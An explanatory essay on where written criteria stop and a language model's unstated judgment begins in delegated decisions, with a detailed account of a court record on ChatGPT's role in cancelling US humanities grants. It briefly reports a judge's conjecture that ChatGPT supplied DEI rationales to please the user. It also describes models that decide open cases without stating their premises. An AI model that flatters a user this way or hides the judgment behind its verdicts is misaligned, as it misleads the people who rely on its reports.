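# Where following specified criteria ends and model discretion begins in delegated decisions

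## When written criteria settle a case and when they do not

Many organisations now delegate decisions to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with text. An employer lists what a job applicant must have, a website lists the kinds of post it forbids, or an examiner lists what earns marks, and a model applies the list to each case. Written criteria decide some cases and leave others undecided, a difficulty that employers and public offices have long faced when delegating to human staff. A model that has to return an answer will return one in both kinds of case, and the answers look alike whether or not the criteria settled the matter.

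The prompt contains the criteria, which are written conditions or standards that the decision should apply, and the case file, which may be a résumé, a post or a benefit claim. The model returns a verdict, often with a reason. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two models for content moderation, describes a simple version in which a developer supplies a policy and the content to classify, and the model returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Older moderation classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and never received the policy, so changing it meant retraining them. When the policy is in the prompt, a developer can change the rules by editing the text, but the model has to fill any gaps in the policy from its training.

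Employers who delegate carefully write down more than a list of qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) separates the job requirements from the screening rules, which set how assessments lead to a shortlist, and from the permissions, which set who may change a rule or approve an exception. The employer also chooses whether the answer should be a yes or no, a score out of 100, a finding on each qualification, or a ranking. A list of criteria for scoring or comparing pieces of work is called a rubric, and a model that applies it is an LLM judge. In practice, delegation is often much looser. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how an Iowa school district, faced with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its whole catalogue. Government staff in the United States also ran humanities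 grants through ChatGPT.

### The test for a settled case

A case is settled when the criteria and the known facts allow only one decision, and open when they allow more than one. In principle, anyone can check whether a case is settled by working out the decision under every combination of permitted readings of the wording, weightings of the criteria, and possible values of the missing facts, and seeing whether the decision ever changes.

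*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of this test for missing facts in medicine. Its cases come from clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold. The minimum total counts every missing item at its lowest possible points, and the maximum total counts each at its highest. A case is settled if the minimum reaches the threshold or the maximum falls short of it, and open otherwise.

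One of the systems, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more add one point each, an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two, and a total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the case is settled even though three of the five items are missing. A second patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes, but their age and stroke history are unknown. Their total could be from one to four, so the case is open. The doctor knows three items about this patient and only two about the first, so the amount of information in a file is a poor guide to whether it is enough to settle the case.

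### Five ways a case stays open

A term is ambiguous in the strict sense when it has several meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Qualified" is also ambiguous, since one hiring manager may use it to mean productive and another to mean good at leading a team. Defining the term usually resolves the ambiguity.

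Specifying which meaning is intended helps much less with vagueness, where a term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. People understand "tall" without being able to name the height at which it starts. A moderation policy can specify that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, but moderators will still see posts that may or may not be harmful enough to remove. The Bible was a borderline case for the Iowa district because some of its passages allude to sex acts. People who write criteria can set an arbitrary cutoff, as the designers of CHADS₂ did when they wrote 75 instead of "elderly", but few people would know how to do that for "harmful" or "relevant".

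Criteria may also conflict when there is no trade-off rule stating which criterion prevails or how much each one counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option and stays within twelve words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each answer passes the two that the other fails. If A's two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Both weightings are compatible with the rubric, so the rubric does not determine a winner. In general, a rubric settles a case only if the same answer scores higher under every permitted weighting. A rubric's author can also write a cautious trade-off rule, under which an answer wins only if it is ahead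 on at least one criterion and behind on none. Every other case is then deferred, which means passing it on undecided, for instance to a person.

Sometimes the rule is clear but the file lacks a fact needed to apply it. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built unemployment benefit claims of this kind from the training materials of Colorado's labour department. One concerned a worker dismissed over drug use on the job, a ground with five statutory requirements, and the researchers withheld the facts on one of them. A competent official would call the claim inconclusive and seek the missing facts. Four leading AI platforms, each with access to the statutes and official guidance, gave the right response to such claims only 15% of the time on average, and otherwise decided the claim. Rewriting the rule can remedy ambiguity, but it would not supply a missing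 fact.

Finally, a case may fall outside every criterion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish cases that sit between two categories from cases that fall outside the whole scheme, where no available label fits. An examiner whose marking scheme has lines for argument, evidence and style gets little guidance from it when a student hands in a dialogue in verse. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin disagreed over whether a judge who runs out of rules is still bound by law. Like that judge, a model that must give a mark has to decide without a rule that covers the case.

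### Three years of relevant experience

Suppose a job posting requires "at least three years of relevant experience", and an applicant has worked two years full-time and two years half-time. The applicant has four years of experience by the calendar, three in full-time equivalent, and two if only full-time work counts. The applicant passes on the first two readings and fails on the third, so the written requirement does not settle the case. Passing on most of the readings does not settle it either, because whoever wrote the posting did not specify that a majority of readings should decide.

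The same wording settles other cases without trouble:

| Applicant's work | Calendar time | Full-time equivalent | Full-time work only | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years full-time, 2 half-time | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | Open |
| 5 years full-time | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | Settled: pass |
| 1 year full-time, 1 half-time | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | Settled: fail |
| 1 year full-time, 3 half-time | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1 year | Open |

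Whether a written criterion settles a decision depends on both the criterion and the case. An ambiguous term in a job posting can cause no problems for years, until someone with an unusual work history applies.

Some institutions that hire many people have written rules for this case. OPM's *General Schedule Operating Manual* (2022), which governs hiring for much of the US civil service, prorates part-time work, so 20 hours a week for 12 months earns 6 months of credit. Under that rule, our applicant has exactly three years and passes. Cal Poly Humboldt's *Calculating Full Time Equivalency* (2025) uses an equivalent formula, weekly hours divided by 40 and multiplied by months of employment. But the university also advises hiring committees to count only 25% of the hours an applicant worked as a student assistant. If the half-time job was a student assistant position, its two years count as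 three months, and the applicant fails. Sensible employers evidently write different rules for part-time work, which is a reason to doubt that the posting's wording implies any one of them.

"Relevant" is also open to interpretation. The US Geological Survey's *Combining Graduate Education and Experience For GS-06—GS-11* credits mixed duties by the share of time spent on qualifying work, so two full-time years with 75% of the time spent on budget work count as 18 months towards a budget post. Our applicant has exactly three years if experience is counted in full-time equivalents, so any irrelevant duties would bring the total below three. Résumés seldom give that breakdown. The criteria may therefore leave the case unsettled because a phrase is ambiguous, "relevant" is vague, and a fact is missing.

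### Latent discretion, and what it is not

To decide an open case, a model needs an added premise, which is a reading, weighting or assumed fact that the criteria and known facts don't supply. For example, it might assume that half-time years count as half when checking whether an applicant meets a three-year requirement. If the model writes "passes, counting part-time work pro rata", a recruiter can see the premise and object to it. A model that writes only "the applicant meets the three-year requirement" has used latent discretion, which is judgment used to decide an open case without saying so.

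Pan and colleagues use a nearly equivalent term for rubrics, "silent value completion", when a model picks a winner that the rubric does not support and states no premise for the choice. They define it by the output alone and make no claim about the model's internal reasoning or intent. It is wise to treat latent discretion the same way, since the term does not imply that the model noticed the alternatives, let alone concealed them.

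Error is a different failing, as when a model passes the applicant with one year full-time and one half-time, who fails the criterion on all three readings. Roy and colleagues found what looks like a real instance when they removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a backend software engineer. The model MiniMax-M3 lowered the résumé's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but still shortlisted it every time the researchers asked for a yes or no. This is an error if "required" means that a résumé without the qualification fails. The researchers warn that if an employer doesn't state that consequence, the model's interpretation determines how strictly the requirement applies. In that case, the shortlisting looks more like discretion.

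Noise is variation in decisions when the same model gets the same case and instructions again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured it by drawing ten scores for each text from the same judge, at a setting that lets a model's output vary. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score. Noise can accompany latent discretion, as when a model counts calendar time on one run and full-time equivalent on the next. But a model that counts calendar time on every run without saying so has no noise, and still uses latent discretion on every applicant like ours.

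Discretion is authorised when whoever wrote the instructions asked for judgment. OPM tells agencies to take a "holistic approach" to applicants in occupations whose entry degree has changed over the years, such as physical therapy. Under Colorado's guidance on workers who quit over a pay cut, which Afane and colleagues reproduce, the adjudicator considers whether the cut affected one person or everyone in the same class of work, the economic conditions, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. Two careful adjudicators could weigh those factors differently and both be doing their job. Unlike with latent discretion, everyone concerned knows that someone used judgment, and an identifiable authority chose to allow it.

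### Interpreting a requirement and waiving it

Interpreting a requirement means deciding what it means and whether the evidence meets it, while waiving it means accepting an applicant whose evidence falls short. As OPM uses the term, a waiver sets aside published requirements so that a particular employee can take a particular post, mostly to spare that person hardship such as a layoff. OPM or an agency grants waivers case by case. A screener who credits half-time work at half its length is interpreting the requirement. Admitting someone with only two years in total because the references are glowing is a waiver. Screeners who may interpret a requirement often have no authority to waive it.

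A shortlist does not show whether the model interpreted a criterion or waived it. Roy and colleagues therefore want the record of each assessment to distinguish the two, so that a reviewer can tell whether an applicant got through on qualifications, on a permitted exception or by mistake. A model can also blur the distinction by adding a premise, as when it treats "three years" as "three years or comparable talent" and so presents a waiver of the requirement as an interpretation of it.

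### Why agreement with people proves less than it seems to

People usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Suppose a recruiter counts full-time equivalent and a model counts calendar time. They agree on the first three applicants in the table and disagree only on the fourth. If a test set had no applicants like the fourth, they would agree perfectly, and the comparison would not show which premise the model had used, or that it had needed one.

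The human verdicts have the same problem. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that many rating tasks have more than one correct answer. If a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but may tick only one box, the record doesn't show that the other answer was acceptable. Variation between raters then reflects a mix of real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention and the forced choice. The researchers had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model that ranked best by the usual comparison performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for multiple correct answers.

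A judge can follow the criteria exactly and still disagree with a person's overall preference. Pan and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that applied the cautious trade-off rule, without error, to human scores from MultiPref. In that data set, four people compare each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. The program contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores on the three criteria, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' scores.

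Agreement among models is no safer a sign that written criteria have settled a case. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a panel of models judged which requirements in regulatory texts an automated checker could verify. A fuller rubric, with a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples, cut the share of disputed items by 30.9 percentage points on the EU's AI Act. Across the regulatory texts, 71 requirements went from disputed to unanimous. The panel was right on 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of those on which it had been unanimous without the extra guidance. Some of that gap must come from the 71 being harder to begin with, but the models still agreed on a wrong answer for about two in five of them.

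## A court record of real use: ChatGPT and US humanities grants

A lawsuit over cancelled US humanities grants made public the prompt, the model's answers and the final decisions from a real case of delegation, which outsiders seldom see together. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued by federal judge Colleen McMahon on 7 May 2026, describes how a government staffer used ChatGPT in March 2025 to find grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). McMahon ruled that the cancellations that followed were unlawful.

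The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally review each application in turn before the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never takes back a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, which involved recipients who had broken the terms. In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

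### The criterion before it reached the model

The review began with an executive order of 20 January 2025 that required agencies to end DEI programmes and grants as far as the law allowed, and to identify organisations that had received federal money to "provide or advance" DEI. The American Council of Learned Societies pointed out in *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the order never defined DEI. McMahon notes that another order issued the same day did define "gender ideology".

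Congress had directed NEH by statute to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The same feature of a grant could therefore count for it under the statute and against it under the order. Statutes outrank executive orders, which provides a trade-off rule of sorts, but the review that followed did not use it.

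NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or gender ideology. This produced a spreadsheet, and no grants were cancelled at this stage.

On 12 March 2025 the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up in January. Neither man had experience in government, administering grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched NEH's grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", which he listed on a spreadsheet tab called "Detection Codes". He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he later admitted were subjective. One of the "craziest" was a virtual-reality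 project about Indigenous knowledge and culture at Mesa Verde National Park.

A keyword list is a poor guide to whether a grant promotes DEI, but it leaves little to interpret, because a description either contains "melting pot" or it doesn't. Anyone who opens the tab can see what the list includes and omits. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, objects in its case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that there were no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". Critics could not examine the next stage this way, because nobody had written down what the model should look for.

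### One question and 120 characters

Wolfson sent the staff spreadsheet on 13 March. Fox then went through the grants that staff had rated "not applicable", looking for more to put, as he later testified, "on the road to termination". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation.

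Fox testified that he did not define DEI for the model and was unsure how it interpreted the term. The model received only each project's description from the spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh had not consulted the applications, the reviewers' comments or the projects' websites.

Some of the discretion in this step was Fox's. The executive order referred to funding to "provide or advance" DEI, but Fox asked whether a project related to DEI "at all". A history of Black children in the Atlantic world, one of the projects the model flagged, could relate to diversity without providing or advancing a DEI programme. By using "at all", Fox also set the cutoff for a vague term about as low as possible.

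The required format also made the model choose yes or no, whereas staff had been able to record a weak connection as "low". Fox gave it no third answer for descriptions with too little detail or for cases that depended on the definition of DEI. An explanation of 120 characters is about twenty words, which is enough to give a reason but hardly enough to also state which meaning of DEI the reason assumes.

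### Three classifications and the readings they needed

One grant supported "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got city governments to rewrite building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. The model answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes", and adding the tag "#DEI". This explanation summarises the project without connecting it to diversity, equity or inclusion. A "yes" needs a further premise, perhaps that equity covers any study of corporate power over the public. Another possible premise is that waste harms some communities more than others, but that is environmental justice, which the executive order listed separately and Fox's prompt left out. It may be fairer to call this classification an error than a use of discretion, since it is hard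 to find a sensible reading of DEI that covers this project. But without a definition of DEI, nobody can show exactly which readings are sensible.

The second project came from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota, which wanted to digitise flap books (books with parts that readers lift) while keeping them interactive. The model wrote that the project would address a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Inclusion in DEI concerns people, but this project would include a kind of book. The model seems to have moved between two meanings of an ambiguous word, which a one-line definition might have prevented. The explanation, as McMahon quotes it, does not mention people who cannot travel to Minnesota, though "inclusivity" could refer to them. When lawyers showed the explanation to Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chair, he agreed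 that it identified no DEI component and said that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

The third classification is harder to dismiss. The grant supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, including surveillance, detention and restrictions on language and religion. McMahon does not quote the model's explanation, but she infers that it answered yes because the study concerned the threatened erasure of an ethnic and religious group. If she is right, the model treated DEI as covering research about any persecuted minority, in any country.

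Some people use the term roughly that way. McMahon adopts an appeal court's description of DEI as conveying the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and a study documenting the repression of the Uyghurs fits that fairly well. She also cites Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers values, policies and practices for building a group culture of equitable and inclusive treatment. The study fits this definition badly because it sets no policy and runs no programme. Either reading was therefore possible, and the model chose the broader one. The administration probably would not have made the same choice if asked, because US governments of both parties, including Trump's first, had condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

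McMahon describes many more classifications. The premises in the last column below are the least that each "yes" seems to require:

| Grant | Model's explanation, in brief | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Celebrates the period's architecture and culture | Any culture's heritage counts as diversity |
| Edition of inscribed laws from ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law | Any historical understanding counts |
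| Digitising Boston Pops concerts, 1958–1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage | Wider public access counts as inclusion |
| Medical humanities course at Georgetown | Improves the well-being of pre-health students | Any benefit to students counts |
| Talks on Chinese American veterans | Recognises these veterans' contributions | Work about an ethnic minority counts |

If the model had applied the first or second of these premises throughout, it would have answered yes for almost everything NEH funds, but it did not. One project offered discussions of literature about war to veterans and serving members of the military and, in separate forums, to people in West Texas. The model answered no, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". It answered yes for the talks on Chinese American veterans, which also focused on veterans. The two descriptions differed in other ways, but McMahon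 concludes that ethnicity made the difference, and the model's explanations support that. In "hundreds of instances", she writes, the explanation rested solely on a particular race, gender or other protected trait. The model seems to have most regularly treated work about a minority or about women as DEI, and to have used looser readings in other cases.

It is unclear how often ChatGPT used the looser ones. Judges pick examples to illustrate a ruling, and the Boston Pops example is in the opinion because it is absurd. McMahon also doesn't report whether Fox ever gave the model the same description twice, so some of the odd answers could be random variation.

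McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him. This is a conjecture, and the West Texas answer counts somewhat against it. It also depends on whether Fox asked his questions in one conversation or in separate ones, since a model that starts afresh each time has no earlier requests to infer anything from. The opinion doesn't specify which he did, or which version of ChatGPT he used.

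### From the spreadsheet to the termination letters

Fox copied the model's explanations word for word into spreadsheets and combined its answers with the staff ratings. The final lists gave each grant a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a short "DEI Rationale". Fox and Cavanaugh presented these lists to McDonald, who had statutory authority over grants. McDonald testified that he did not know of ChatGPT's part in the review, and that he considered AI unsuitable for choosing which grants to terminate.

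McDonald could still see that some of the rationales were weak. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that wherever the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The written reasons helped to the extent that a reader who knew the field could find fault with them. But McDonald did not know that a language model had written them from a few lines of description, and he had no power to act on his objections.

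Grant recipients learned much less. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The version McMahon reproduces says that the grant no longer serves the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH is redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It does not mention DEI or give the rationale for the particular grant. Such a letter would have given the library in Minnesota little basis for objecting to the model's reading of "inclusivity".

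The court almost missed it as well, because the government at first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them dealt with keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered the government to look further, and it produced about 3,700 more. This second search and the questioning of officials under oath brought out the prompt, the explanations and the testimony about them. Most people affected by a delegated decision have no comparable way to find out how it was made.

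### What a "yes" changed

The DOGE lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that officials terminated because of a DEI label, which leaves roughly 420 that lost their funding without one.

That remainder reflects a change of aim during the review. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh eventually made clear that they were targeting any grant that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration", whether or not it related to DEI. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A "yes" from the model was therefore enough to end a grant, and a grant that received a "no" still had little protection.

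McMahon does not say how many grants staff had rated "not applicable" and ChatGPT then changed to "yes", which would be an obvious measure of the model's influence. Her figure of 1,057 combines grants labelled through the staff ratings with grants labelled by ChatGPT. She also describes the scope of the ChatGPT review in two ways, once as covering the "not applicable" grants and once as covering each grant description in NEH's spreadsheet. The cell range she cites for the prompt covers 1,162 rows, which doesn't settle which account is right.

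One could probably work out the number from the exhibits by comparing each staff rating with the model's answer for the same grant. It would be useful for showing how far the model's reading of DEI differed from that of people who knew the agency's work. But it would not show how many grants were lost because of the model, since Fox and Cavanaugh also cancelled grants with no DEI label, and on the eve of the terminations they added more that staff had rated "not applicable".

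### Whose classifications they were

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the model's output an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government could identify a grant where he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue.

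Fox also defended the model's answers under oath. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence after the American Civil War. The model had labelled it DEI on the grounds that the massacre significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed and said the film was "focused on a singular race". He also agreed that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI, because it dealt with Jewish culture and women's voices. He testified that he had not done anything to make sure the model's conception of DEI would not discriminate by race.

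McMahon held that AI-generated classifications the government adopts in its official actions are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they penalised grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. She also found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her order requires the government to rescind the termination notices but does not require immediate payment.

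This settles who is responsible, and it seems right that an official who leaves a term undefined should answer for the definition the model returns. It mostly leaves open where each reading came from, because the law did not require an answer. In deciding that the grant recipients could sue as a group, McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". What mattered was that someone, or ChatGPT, had applied the label and that officials then acted on it. The court therefore did not need to decide what DEI means or separate the model's judgment from Fox's.

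The case has since gone to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. According to an undated summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, the court is still considering whether the terminations violated equal protection.

On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a different case, a dispute over grants to researchers at the University of California, according to CBS News's *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The two cases are easy to confuse because some of the California grants also came from NEH, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The refusal leaves in place a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeal court, that the California cuts probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon took her account of DEI as a viewpoint from that ruling, but the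 justices were not reviewing her decision, and the Second Circuit does not have to follow the Ninth.

### Why the model's share cannot be isolated

Even if Fox had given ChatGPT the dictionary definition of DEI and it had then returned "no" for the flap books, the plastics history and the Uyghur study, all three might well have lost their funding. The officials wanted to cancel grants from the Biden years, and McDonald described the objective as "a clean slate". They had a keyword list and the staff ratings before they had the model's answers, and they spared very few grants of any kind.

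Fox's testimony raises a similar difficulty. When lawyers asked how he had decided what counted as a minority, he replied that it was anything "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender", which is close to the reading the model applied most regularly. Fox may have held this view from the start, and the model happened to apply the same reading. Or he may have had no settled view and adopted the model's reading after going through several hundred confidently worded explanations. His testimony, which he gave as a defendant after the terminations, is consistent with both possibilities.

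The problem is milder in the case of the Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen library books in 2023. Its officials took the phrase "sex acts" from a state law, but they had to comply with that law and had their own reasons to be cautious. A list of removed books would reflect both their caution and the model's reading of the phrase.

Separating criteria-following from model discretion in the NEH case would require giving the same model the same grant descriptions under several definitions of DEI, repeating each run to measure random variation, and keeping the results from anyone who wanted a particular answer. Fox ran one prompt that did not define DEI and used the answers to decide which grants to cancel.

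## Legal and philosophical accounts of discretion under rules

A definition of DEI would probably have kept the flap books off the list of grants that ChatGPT flagged, but someone would still have had to decide whether the Uyghur study met it. Most legal philosophers think better drafting could not remove the need for such decisions altogether, though they disagree about what a decision-maker is doing when the written rules don't settle a case.

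### Why rules run out

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. Nobody can deduce the answer to a penumbral case, because the deduction would need a premise such as "roller skates are vehicles", which is the point in dispute.

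Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gives two reasons why even an ideal drafter could not remove it. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unformed. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but it has not decided whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because nobody thought of them. The council may therefore have had no intention about toy cars for anyone to discover. Similarly, a model that tries to infer what an employer wanted done about half-time work may be looking for an intention the employer never had.

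A drafter can still make the rule cover every case by defining "vehicle" as, for example, anything with wheels and a motor. That would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also ban motorised wheelchairs. Hart objected that such definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He thought this was a bigger problem in some fields than in others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, can be listed as exceptions. A "fair rate" for a public utility or "reasonable care" in an accident case depends on too many shifting facts, so legislatures state a loose standard and leave the rest to regulators or courts. Criteria such as "qualified" and "harmful" seem much closer to "fair rate" than to the rule against killing.

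Worked examples don't avoid the problem either. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to behave the same way. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he may put the hat back on inside. A model given three sample decisions in a prompt similarly has to work out which features of the samples matter.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, denied that a rule's language could settle even the core cases by itself. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet the rule was hardly aimed at it. But the example is troubling only because the wording does give an answer, and an unwelcome one. It shows that somebody has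 to choose between wording and purpose when the two diverge. Calling a case settled therefore assumes that the decision-maker has to apply the words as they stand, and whoever writes the criteria can state whether that is so.

### Rules for applying rules

A second rule that explains how to apply the first also needs interpretation. If an employer defined relevant experience as "experience that prepares the applicant for the duties of the post", the employer would then need to explain "prepares". Hart makes this point about the canons that lawyers use to interpret statutes. The canons reduce uncertainty, but they also consist of general words, so they cannot "provide for their own interpretation".

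The philosopher Saul Kripke took the regress much further in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose you have never dealt with a number that is 57 or larger, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have ever done fits both. If you reply that you learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic reinterprets the words of that rule too. Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy, but he finds no fact about you that rules it out.

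If every application of a rule needed an interpretation, no case would ever be settled, because each interpretation would need another. *The Paradox in PU § 201* presents Wittgenstein as attacking the idea that an act of interpretation must always come between an expression and its use. People who have learned arithmetic simply answer 125 when asked to add 68 and 57. Hart's plain cases have a similar basis, since they are the familiar ones on which people generally agree. The regress therefore ends in shared practice rather than a final rule.

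A language model that has no further instruction about half-time work continues in whatever way its training made likely. This will often match human practice, because the model learned from human writing. Where it doesn't, the operator can add another sentence to the prompt, but the model's training will also affect how it reads that sentence.

### Weak and strong discretion

Hart concluded that a judge in the penumbra makes a choice that may be reasonable but that the law does not dictate. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, replied that "discretion" has several senses and that Hart's conclusion depends on the strongest of them. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because working out who they are takes judgment. An umpire whose call nobody can overrule has discretion in another weak sense, because he has the last word.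 A sergeant told to take any five men has strong discretion, because the order gives no standard for choosing, so no choice of five men would disobey it, even a stupid one.

Dworkin held that judges never have strong discretion, because principles bind them when the rules do not settle a case. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. On Dworkin's account, rules either apply or do not, while principles have weight, and a judge has a duty to find the decision they best support. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion about discretion and the distinction between rules and principles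 on which it rests.

Dworkin and Hart disagree about whether principles can determine a single answer when nobody has written down their weights. The two answers about getting to campus are a small example of the difficulty, since swapping the weights changed which answer won. If two conscientious judges weigh the principles differently, Dworkin would say one of them is mistaken, while Hart would accept that both had decided properly. On either view, the written criteria alone do not settle the case.

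Dworkin's distinction between using judgment to apply a standard and choosing without one is still useful for delegated decisions. An employer who asks for three years of relevant experience wants the best reading of that phrase, given the job, the law on equal treatment and how the firm has treated earlier applicants. The model is therefore in the position of Dworkin's sergeant who is ordered to take his five most experienced men, rather than the one told to pick any five. If the model returns only a verdict, the employer cannot tell whether it interpreted the criterion or chose freely.

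### From front-line staff to artificial discretion

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, studied officials who, unlike judges, mostly do not hear arguments or publish reasons. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers develop routines and shortcuts to cope with too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals. Those routines become, in effect, the policy that the public gets. Lipsky's account adds a source of discretion that Hart's leaves out, since an official may have a clear rule but no time to apply it properly.

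Discretion can also enter at two points in the same decision. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a health authority that inspects fruit sellers and, on finding rotten fruit, may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the offence. The inspector uses judgment to decide whether the fruit is rotten and again to choose the penalty. German law permits a fully automated administrative decision only if a statute authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. If Hart is right about open texture, the second condition is hard to guarantee for a whole category of decisions, because a category with no open cases so far may still produce one. Covilla would allow AI in some discretionary decisions, provided officials still meet their duties of care and reason-giving and courts can review the result.

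Young, Bullock and Lecy's *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019) proposed a framework for deciding when a machine should exercise such judgment. They define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, so both people and software can exercise it. They compare human and artificial discretion across tasks that vary in specificity and environments that vary in complexity, using five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. They conclude that artificial discretion can increase scale, lower cost and improve quality, but raises serious concerns on the last three criteria.

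Task specificity has since become less of a barrier to automation. A programmer who automated the three-year requirement in conventional software had to enter a value for a half-time year, and might have asked the employer what it should be. An employer can now give a language model the requirement as written, and so automate the task without anyone noticing that it was never fully specified.

### Ambiguity collapse and the replies to it

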